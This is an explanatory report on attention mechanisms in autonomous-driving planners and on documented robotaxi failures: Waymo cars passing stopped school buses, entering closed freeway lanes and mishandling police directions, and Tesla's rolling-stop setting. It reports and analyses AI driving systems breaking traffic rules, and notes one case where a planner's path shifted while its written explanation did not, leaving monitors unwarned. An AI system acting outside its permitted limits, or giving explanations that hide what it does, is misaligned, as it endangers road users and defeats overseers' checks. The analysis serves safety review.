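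### Turning up the attention on one car

*Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) directly tested how an added bias affects a trained model, Alpamayo-R1. The model takes camera images, writes a short explanation of its next action and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. In 50 synthetic lane-change scenes, a detector located a vehicle ahead, and a program added a bias of up to 4 to the attention scores of the image patches showing it. A bias of 4 multiplies those patches' terms in the attention softmax by about 55.

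Applying the largest bias to the last eight of the model's 36 layers moved the path by 17 centimetres on average, and by about 1.4 metres sideways in one scene. In a smaller test on five scenes, biasing all 36 layers moved the path by 68 centimetres on average, while biasing only the first eight moved it by 2 centimetres.

When the other vehicle stayed ahead, the path tended to shift towards it. An engineer who used a bias to make the model more careful around a hazard could therefore bring the car closer to it. The researchers treat the direction of the shift as tentative because it comes from inspecting the paths. They also did not try the same bias on an empty patch of road, so the shift may have little to do with the vehicle. In this offline test, the planner's own randomness moved the path about 30 times as far as the bias did, so the team used the same random numbers with and without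 the bias.

The model's written explanation never changed, because in this software the bias reached only the part of the model that plans the path. Someone monitoring the car by reading its explanations would have had no warning that the path had moved.

### Biases that researchers have built in

Dong and Guo (2025), in *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, use a bias that favours recent time steps rather than particular regions of the road. Their network predicts collision risk from the last ten steps. The bias is 0 for the newest step and falls by 0.2 for each earlier one, to −1.8 for the oldest. If the scores were otherwise equal, the newest step would have a weight of 21 per cent and the oldest 3.5 per cent, instead of 10 per cent each.

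This network only makes predictions. A separate policy, which has no attention mechanism, drives simulated cars by setting their acceleration over the last 30 metres before a junction. The predicted risk enters that policy's reward, so the bias influences the driving only through training. In one test scene, the researchers changed the car's latest action from hard acceleration to hard braking. The predicted risk fell from 0.99 to 0.29 with the bias, but only from 0.042 to 0.039 without it. The policy trained with the biased predictor had shorter waits and queues than the one trained with the unbiased predictor. Collision rates differed only slightly, at 0.061 per cent with the biased predictor, 0.076 per cent with the unbiased one and 0.068 per cent with no predictor.

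The rest of the reward matters at least as much for whether cars freeze. During training, Dong and Guo counted any car that almost stopped inside the junction as having collided, which discourages stopping there. Their published formula also adds the predicted risk to the reward with a weight of +3. This would reward dangerous driving, so the plus sign is presumably an error in the paper.

Tamaru, Li and Ran (2026), in *Behavior-Grounded Lane Representation Learning for Multi-Task Traffic Digital Twins*, come closer to a bias tied to the road. For each pair of neighbouring lanes, their network computes a bias from the differences in the vehicles' sideways position and speed and from the ratio of traffic in the two lanes, using weights learned in training. The system learns from 16 roadside cameras in Wisconsin and does not drive a car. It matches lanes seen by different cameras, detects unusual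 traffic and generates lane shapes. In the matching task, it made no errors on leftmost and rightmost lanes. A driving policy could use such a bias to recognise an overtaking lane, but the bias describes how people use the lane, including any habitual speeding, not who is allowed to enter it.

*On-Road Object Importance Estimation* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a "traffic rule guidance" module that helps a network judge which objects in a dashcam video matter to the driver. This module also does not drive a car. It uses attention to combine the positions of lane markings with information about each object, then multiplies the result by either 1 or a very small number, depending on whether the markings seem relevant to that object. Adding lane information without this multiplication lowered the network's average precision, a measure of how well it picks out important objects,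 from 52 to 46, while adding it with the multiplication raised the score to 60. The researchers explain that lane markings matter little for some objects, such as cars parked at the roadside.

As an example of how traffic rules affect attention, Nan and colleagues say that a driver may consider an oncoming car unimportant if a lane marking separates the two vehicles. This is reasonable while both stay in their lanes. But a car that is about to pass the van will cross the marking, which makes the oncoming car the most important object in the scene. If a driving policy used the module to decide what to ignore, it could apply the rule and ignore the oncoming car even when it was about to cross the marking.

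Biases inside planners mostly deal with distance or bookkeeping. *S4-Driver* (2025) describes a planner with a learned bias for each range of distances between tokens, which cut the average error of its planned paths by about 2 per cent. A simpler bias proportional to distance increased the error by about 3 per cent. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes a network that computes how quickly road users' scores fall with distance. This could be a drawback for a car passing the van, since by the earlier calculation an oncoming car at 30 mph matters from about 145 metres away.

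*VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bias of −log 3 in a version of its planner that stores three tokens for each image patch. The bias divides each of these tokens' terms by three, so that the patches do not outweigh the rest of the input merely because they have three times as many tokens.

### How the reward changes attention

Engineers can also change attention without adding a bias, by changing the reward from which the network learns its attention scores. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies that drive in simulation on scenes from Waymo's recordings. The policies have the same architecture and training data but different rewards, each of which adds terms to the one before. The table shows the share of attention that went to points along the planned route and to the layout of the road.

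| Reward | Terms | Scenes | Route | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light | 3 | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| Minimal | Adds +0.2 for progress and −0.2 for leaving the route | 50 | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| Complete | Adds +0.2 for comfort, −0.1 for speeding and up to −0.2 for being within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 50 | 16.4% | 52.1% |

The policy with no reward for following the route paid little attention to it, but this result comes from only three scenes. The comparison between the other two policies is better supported. The complete reward halved the share of attention given to the route and raised the share given to other road users from 4.2 to 5.6 per cent. Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute this increase to the penalty for near-collisions, which they think teaches the policy to keep paying attention to other vehicles even when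 nothing is wrong. In calm periods, the policy trained with the complete reward paid more attention to other road users in 16 of 26 scenes, and the same or less in the other ten. Because the complete reward added three terms at once, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

More attention to other vehicles did not make driving safer in these scenes. The complete policy ended eight of its 50 drives early by colliding or leaving the road, while the minimal policy ended none that way. On a much larger set of scenes, the two policies were about equally accurate, at 97.4 and 97.3 per cent.

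Attention also appears to be a poor guide to how strongly a reward enforces a rule. All three rewards have the same red-light penalty, but the share of attention left over for traffic lights and the car's own state was about 26 per cent under the complete reward and 20 per cent under the minimal one. Because the attention weights always add up to 1, a reward term about the route can change how much attention a traffic light receives.

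### Does attention show what a policy relies on?

Benabdelouahad and colleagues do not claim that attention explains a policy's decisions. A high weight means that a lot of information from a token is passed on, but later calculations may make little use of it. For instance, the network in *Discrete-WAM* (2026) gives the sky high attention weights. The paper interprets this mainly as spare attention being placed where it does no harm, since the weight has to be assigned to some token.

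Researchers can test whether a policy relies on something by changing it and seeing whether the planned path changes. Zhang and colleagues did this with VLG-Drive, which plans from three front cameras. They replaced selected patches of the planner's input with the average patch from the same camera, then recomputed the path.

| Patches replaced | Average shift in the path |
|---|---|
| The 5% with the most attention | 0.717 m |
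| A random 5% | 0.066 m |
| The 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 m |

Attention does indicate which patches this planner relies on. The patches along the route ahead received about six times their proportional share of attention, and replacing them moved the path by 0.414 metres, compared with 0.043 metres for the same number of random patches. The test covered only 12 scenes and did not check whether the new path was lawful.

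VLG-Drive relied on the right part of the road but did not always stay on it. When a benchmark started the car away from its recorded position, the planner scored only 71.7 per cent for staying within the drivable area. Its training had no term for the edge of the road, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding one.

The results of a much larger test were less favourable to attention. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, studied PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects instead of images. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed one object at a time and counted it as relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres. They checked whether attention identified the same objects.

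On straight roads with one lane in each direction, attention found the relevant object 98 per cent of the time when there was one. At junctions the figure was about 85 per cent, and in scenes with two relevant objects it found only about half of them. Even at a strict setting, only about half the objects that attention picked out at junctions were relevant, and only 28 per cent on the simplest roads. In one junction scene, it picked out the car directly ahead, which was driving away, and missed the one crossing the planner's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the planner learned this focus from the automated expert it copied, which sets its speed mainly by the vehicle in front.

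The two results are compatible because heavily attended parts of a scene can matter more on average even though attention does not reliably show which vehicle caused the car to brake. After a car froze or ran a light, an investigator would ask what caused that particular action, so an attention map would be weak evidence.

Changing the input is a better test. The Tartu researchers hid the stop lines and found that their policy drove almost exactly as before. In the van scene, an engineer could replace the solid line with a dashed one. If the planned path stays the same, the policy is not using the line type in that scene, however much attention the line receives.

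The same method can help explain a standstill. If the car does not pass the van, the engineer can remove each of the other objects on its own and see whether the car moves. But this can miss overlapping causes. If two oncoming cars are each enough to keep the car waiting, removing either one changes nothing, and both appear irrelevant. The engineer would have to remove both at once to see that they were the reason.

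## What the record of robotaxis on public roads shows

Robotaxi companies rarely publish how their policies weigh one rule against another, so outsiders can usually tell what a car did in an incident but seldom why. The best evidence about causes comes from recalls, because a company that recalls its software in the United States must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Some of those descriptions concern which rule took priority.

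The record is also uneven. A federal order requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA, but not cases where a car blocks a lane without hitting anything. Most stoppages therefore become known through bystanders' videos and complaints, and most illegal manoeuvres through police tickets and letters from schools. The recent cases mainly involve Waymo, which drove about two million miles a week in late 2025, so a long list of incidents does not by itself show that its cars are worse than anyone else's.

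### Cars that stop and stay stopped

In early March 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly got stuck while turning right at the junction of Washington Boulevard and Robertson Boulevard in Culver City, California. Drivers behind them had to change lanes to get past. FOX 11 based its report, *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*, on residents' accounts and a visit to the junction. The station suggests possible triggers, such as the kerb, the pedestrians or the timing of the lights, but has no evidence for any of them. Waymo had not replied to the station's questions.

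These accounts concern one turn. If a collision penalty were far too high, cars would probably get stuck at busy junctions all over Los Angeles, so a local cause seems more likely, perhaps a road layout that differs from the car's map. But a slightly excessive penalty could also make cars get stuck only where the view is poor or the turn is tight. Nuro's experiments suggest another possibility, that the planner had no suitable path to choose from.

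CarScoops describes a standoff between three Waymo cars on a dead-end street in San Francisco's North Beach. Two stopped nose to side, blocking the way, and the third stopped when it arrived. A Waymo employee eventually came and cleared the street.

The two cars in North Beach may have touched while one was turning. Drivers generally have to stop after a collision, so those cars may have been right to stand still, and the third had nowhere to go. The incident is better evidence that the cars could not sort out a blocked street without help than that they were too cautious to begin with. It may not have been a standoff in which identical policies each waited for the others to move. The Tartu policy did get into similar standoffs, although with scripted cars.

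Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied the more ordinary encounters that lead to needless stops in *The Halting Problem* (2023). They analysed videos that people had posted online of Waymo cars and of Teslas using Full Self-Driving software, concentrating on yielding, in which two road users settle who will go first. Some cars did not yield when they should have, and others did not go when someone yielded to them.

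Brown and colleagues treat movement on the road as a form of communication. When a driver slows down early, others take it as an offer to let them through. Suppose a robotaxi stops short of a narrow gap because it can't predict what an oncoming driver will do. The driver takes the stop as an invitation and starts to move. If the robotaxi then edges forward, the driver brakes, and both are stationary again. A reward that scores standing still as zero leaves out the effect that stopping has on other people.

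Online videos cannot show how often this happens, because people post the striking cases. In a January 2023 letter to California's regulators, San Francisco's transport agencies reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and December 2022, mostly on streets used by public transport. The cars belonged mainly to Cruise, which General Motors has since closed. The city had to rely on emergency calls, its own staff and social media, so the true number was probably higher. The count also can't be converted to a rate and compared with today's cars, because it doesn't include the distance driven or the length of each stop.

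Waymo has explained one large set of stoppages. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action, and Waymo cars stood still at some of the dark junctions. Waymo said its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its decision before it goes. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the workers fell behind, and the cars waited for answers.

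If this account is right, the policy had the correct rule and often applied it. The cars that waited did so because they had to ask for confirmation, a requirement Waymo had introduced out of caution when it had fewer cars on the road. The requirement caused little delay while requests were rare. Lowering the policy's penalty weights would not have helped a car that was waiting for a person to reply.

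### Waymo and the school buses

American traffic law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm retracts. Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly for months, even though it is one of the easier rules to encode, like stopping at a red light.

The federal investigation began with a news report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 22 September 2025 a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. The agency had only one report, but it considered similar earlier incidents highly likely because Waymo's cars drive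 so many miles.

Waymo gave a possible explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. When a car was stopped for a school bus, its software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then drive on to get out of the way.

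Those features predated the problem, which appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. It changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do, and afterward the cars sometimes wrongly determined that they were in the way.

Waymo does not disclose whether it uses weights, rankings or something else here, but a simple model with invented numbers shows how such a fault can stay hidden. Suppose blocking a priority vehicle carries a penalty of 10 and passing a stopped school bus carries a penalty of 2. If b is the estimated probability that the car is blocking the bus, it drives on when:

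10 × b > 2

The threshold is 20 per cent. If the old prediction method estimated b at 5 per cent in these scenes, the car stayed where it was and did well in every school bus test. If the new method estimates b at 60 per cent, the car drives past the children. The two penalties were in the wrong proportion from the start and have not changed, so a company that checks its traffic rules only when it edits them would miss the error.

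Waymo could have repaired the prediction, the priorities or both. The remedy it describes changes the priorities, so that staying out of the way no longer outranks staying stopped for a school bus. In the model, this is like raising the second penalty above 10, so that the car stays stopped even when it is certain that it is in the way. This repair is sensible because it still works if a later release makes the predictions worse again, but it requires the car to recognise the flashing lights or the stop arm.

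According to the recall form, Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, a safety committee decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the behaviour, but knew of 12 traffic citations, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November. Before deciding on a recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps in judging the added danger to children, but the manoeuvre is unlawful however often human drivers do it.

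Two details suggest that the priority features were not the only cause. The engineers found the fault while looking into "increased rates" of such events, which implies that the cars had passed some buses before the August release. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, also refers to 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. Austin alone therefore had more incidents than the 12 citations, so either some incidents led to no citation or Waymo attributed some of them to another cause.

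The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, and Topka asked whether the company would do so. Keeping the cars off the road at those times would have been crude but reliable, since it doesn't depend on finding the fault. NHTSA followed up with a formal request for information, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Brady (2025) reports that the agency wanted a list of similar incidents by 20 January 2026.

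Before that deadline, Waymo cars were involved in more incidents with Austin school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate carmakers, is looking into incidents there on 12 and 14 January. The second involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a car in Austin that correctly stopped behind a school bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. Changing the car's priorities would not prevent this kind of violation if the operator's answer can override them. Germany's law relies on a remote supervisor to approve unusual manoeuvres, so the same risk would arise there whenever the supervisor misreads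 the scene.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. In its summary, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and finds that most of those identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. The agency is investigating whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

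This shows that the cars kept passing school buses after the recall, but the fix may still have made them do so less often. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the completion of the fix. Roughly 50 more weeks passed before the query opened, perhaps 36 of them in term time. If NHTSA's count runs up to the query, most of the incidents would fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped by 70 per cent.

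The change in the rate is not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has marked the total as confidential. The public figures also differ. Reuters reported 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, while NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district.

Waymo replied that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received "no citations since March". This is some evidence of progress, but citations are a poor measure of how often a car breaks the rule. Waymo's engineers identified the first known event, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on, but it led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A better measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car remained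 stopped, which Waymo is well placed to calculate.

None of this contradicts Waymo's broader claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Brady notes that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support that claim. A car can break a particular rule often and still have few crashes, especially if it detects pedestrians reliably. Waymo makes this argument in its recall form, noting that its systems for detecting people kept working while its cars passed the buses. But the rule exists because a child can step out from in front of a bus, where neither drivers nor sensors can detect them.

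A separate case shows that an open standard is much harder to judge. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) reports that the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and that, according to Waymo, the injuries were minor. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver would slow down there, perhaps to well below the speed limit. To judge the car's driving, someone has to decide how slow would have been slow enough, rather than check a fact such as whether a school bus's stop arm was out.

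### Closed motorway lanes

Waymo's cars have also driven into freeway lanes closed for construction, and the company recalled 3,871 vehicles over this in June 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first 13 entries, and coverage of a second recall in November describes the rest.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
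|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Began a review on 20 April |
| 19 April | 5 | Passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information on closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed lanes | Updated the software on 6 November |
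| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes closed with cones | Later stopped all freeway driving |

Waymo says that in the May events the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The second cause is a wrong trade-off between risks. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards, but one could be the danger of stopping in a live freeway lane. A planner that weighs this danger heavily could choose a gap between the cones instead of stopping.

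In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety engineer Koopman suggests a less flattering explanation, that a car might enter the closed road to get around backed-up traffic and keep making progress. The two explanations require different fixes, and the published description does not show which is right.

The June software addressed both of the causes Waymo gave. It improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is sensible because slowing reduces the danger to workers even if the car never becomes certain. Waymo also gave its cars better information about planned closures and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

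Less than four months later, the cars were entering closed lanes again. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of the later fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that recognition was at least part of the remaining problem. Waymo's update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure" to such lanes, but three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

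California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways across the country. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole fleet. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from these events, and it was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

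Koopman's complaint about quick fixes has some merit here. The company corrected the fault it had identified, returned to the freeway, and met the same kind of scene in a form that the correction did not cover. A quick fix is still better than leaving a known fault in place, but success on the scenes that prompted it is weak evidence of how the cars will handle the next construction site, where the cones may be further apart or the sign may be missing.

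Construction zones are especially difficult for region terms because cones change where cars may drive, often overnight, while the painted lines stay where they were. If a program calculates the lane-centre bonus from a stored map, a car driving down the middle of a closed lane receives the full bonus. Waymo has not disclosed whether its software contains such a term. Any company that uses one needs a way to switch it off when the cones don't match the map.

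Slowing down without stopping is a related fault, and it led to a Waymo recall in May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that a car on a faster road might slow but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. In the first known school-bus event, the car similarly slowed to 5 mph and carried on. This behaviour can result from a penalty that shrinks as the car slows, a check that gives credit for beginning to brake, or uncertainty about whether the water is deep or the bus is loading. The recall forms do not show which of these was the cause.

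### When an officer replaces the sign

Some of the most revealing failures came when a person's directions overrode the posted rules. In November 2026, police on a California freeway were running a rolling roadblock. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, holding back traffic so that others can clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. No sign shows the lower speed, and the lane markings don't change. Drivers are expected to understand from the patrol car's movements that they must stay behind it.

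A Waymo car tried to overtake a patrol car and, Rivers reports, drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Waymo has not published the reasons for this manoeuvre. From the outside, it resembles the car that mounts the pavement to get past the van, since the Waymo car used a strip of road that the obstruction did not cover. The car may have treated the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle, which drivers are often allowed to pass, rather than as the source of a temporary rule. If so, a higher penalty for using the shoulder would have kept the car off the shoulder without teaching it to stay behind the police.

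Waymo's second November recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall came after a collision in which a car was obeying an officer until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

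The published description does not cover what the car did next or why, but it shows that ranking an officer above a traffic light is not enough, because the car had given the officer priority. An instruction to wait stays in force when a lorry passes between the officer and the car, so the policy has to remember the instruction while the officer is out of view. Gigaflow's network would fail here because it has no memory. Once the officer disappeared from its inputs, it would have only the traffic light to follow.

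A car can also follow an officer's hand signal for too long. If the officer has gone back to the patrol car and the lights are working normally, a car still obeying the last signal to stop could wait through repeated green lights. An engineer has to decide how long the signal should apply once the car can no longer see the officer. Ten seconds might be too short if a bus in slow traffic is blocking the view, and far too long if the officer has clearly walked away. A person would use other clues, such as whether other drivers have gone back to following the lights.

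Hogan argues more generally that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules, and describes a case that a simple ranking would get wrong, in which someone who isn't a police officer waves the car through a red light. If the policy obeys everyone who waves, a prankster can send it into cross traffic. If it obeys only people in uniform, it may ignore a construction worker with the authority to direct it. As with the van, the priority is easy to state, but it is hard to recognise when it applies.

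### Rolling stops as a setting

Waymo presents its traffic violations as defects, but Tesla once offered one as a feature. Early versions of its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver must supervise, could pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach without stopping completely. Owners enabled this "rolling stop" through the car's driving profiles.

After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles in early 2022 and removed the function with a software update. Its recall report, 22V-037, lists the conditions under which a car would roll through a junction without stopping. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph in good visibility and have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Every road into the junction also needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop. Tesla knew of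 no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

These conditions are more careful than a penalty weight. With a low stop-sign penalty, a car could run a stop sign anywhere if that saved enough time, even on fast roads, whereas Tesla allowed it only at slow and apparently empty junctions. In effect, the company had written a fairly thoughtful exception to the stop-sign law, but the law contains no such exception. Many human drivers also roll through empty junctions, but Tesla had made doing so an explicit menu option.

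One practical argument for the function is that drivers behind may not expect a full stop at an empty junction and could run into a car that makes one. NHTSA accepted the opposing argument, that entering without stopping can increase the risk of a collision. All of Tesla's safeguards depended on the car detecting other people, so a condition such as "no cyclist detected" gave no protection to a cyclist the cameras had missed. A full stop protects that cyclist by giving the car and its driver a second look.

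Removing the setting did not end the rolling stops. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because the same software might act unsafely around junctions, such as by entering one with a stop sign without stopping completely. This time the rolling stop was a fault rather than a setting, so engineers had no single switch to turn off. The recall doesn't give the cause, which could be imitation, late braking or a failure to see the sign.

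Tesla still offers driving profiles that differ in assertiveness. In October 2025 it added one called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information, and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic law. That month the agency also opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Tesla's driving software had run red lights and driven against traffic. The investigation covers the software as a whole, so it does not show that Mad Max causes violations.

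Such a profile could be harmless or unlawful, depending on which settings it changes. Accepting a slightly smaller gap when joining a main road is a matter of style, within limits, but exceeding the speed limit is an offence under any profile. The self-play experiments suggest that a profile could also have unintended effects, since changing Gigaflow's lane-centre setting also changed which lane the car used. A company that offers an assertive profile would need to test whether it alters compliance with rules it was not meant to affect.

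### Making robotaxis more assertive

Waymo does not give its passengers such a menu, but the Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that the company had been making its cars more assertive in San Francisco, where they had begun to behave more like local taxi drivers. Waymo's reason was that very passive cars disrupt the traffic around them, which becomes a larger problem as a fleet grows. The study by Distelzweig and colleagues, in which cautious simulated cars blocked other vehicles, lends this some support.

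Training cars to drive more assertively may also train them to break rules. The school-bus recall comes closest to a documented case. A feature intended to stop the car from obstructing others led it to drive past a bus that the law required it to wait for. The faulty release went out in the same period as the reported change in driving style. But Waymo attributes the violations to the feature for priority vehicles and to new predictions, and no published evidence connects them to a general increase in assertiveness.

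In his account of the freeway incidents, Hogan thinks Waymo's cars avoid collisions well enough that the rolling roadblock would probably not have ended very badly, but that regulators will not accept even a small chance of a car forcing its way through. Police and road workers need to know that a closed lane will stay empty, and a car that enters one takes away that assurance even if it drives slowly and carefully and hits nobody.

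The disagreement is partly about which situations the word "assertive" covers. A car that takes a safe gap at a junction is doing what it has a right to do, as a competent driver would, but a car that passes a stopped school bus or drives between cones is using road that the law has temporarily closed to it. A single setting that made the car readier to go would affect both decisions. Engineers could avoid this by keeping the closures outside the trade-off, so that the setting changes which gaps the car accepts but not whether it waits for the bus. They would still have to ensure that the car recognises the bus, the cones and the officer's raised hand.
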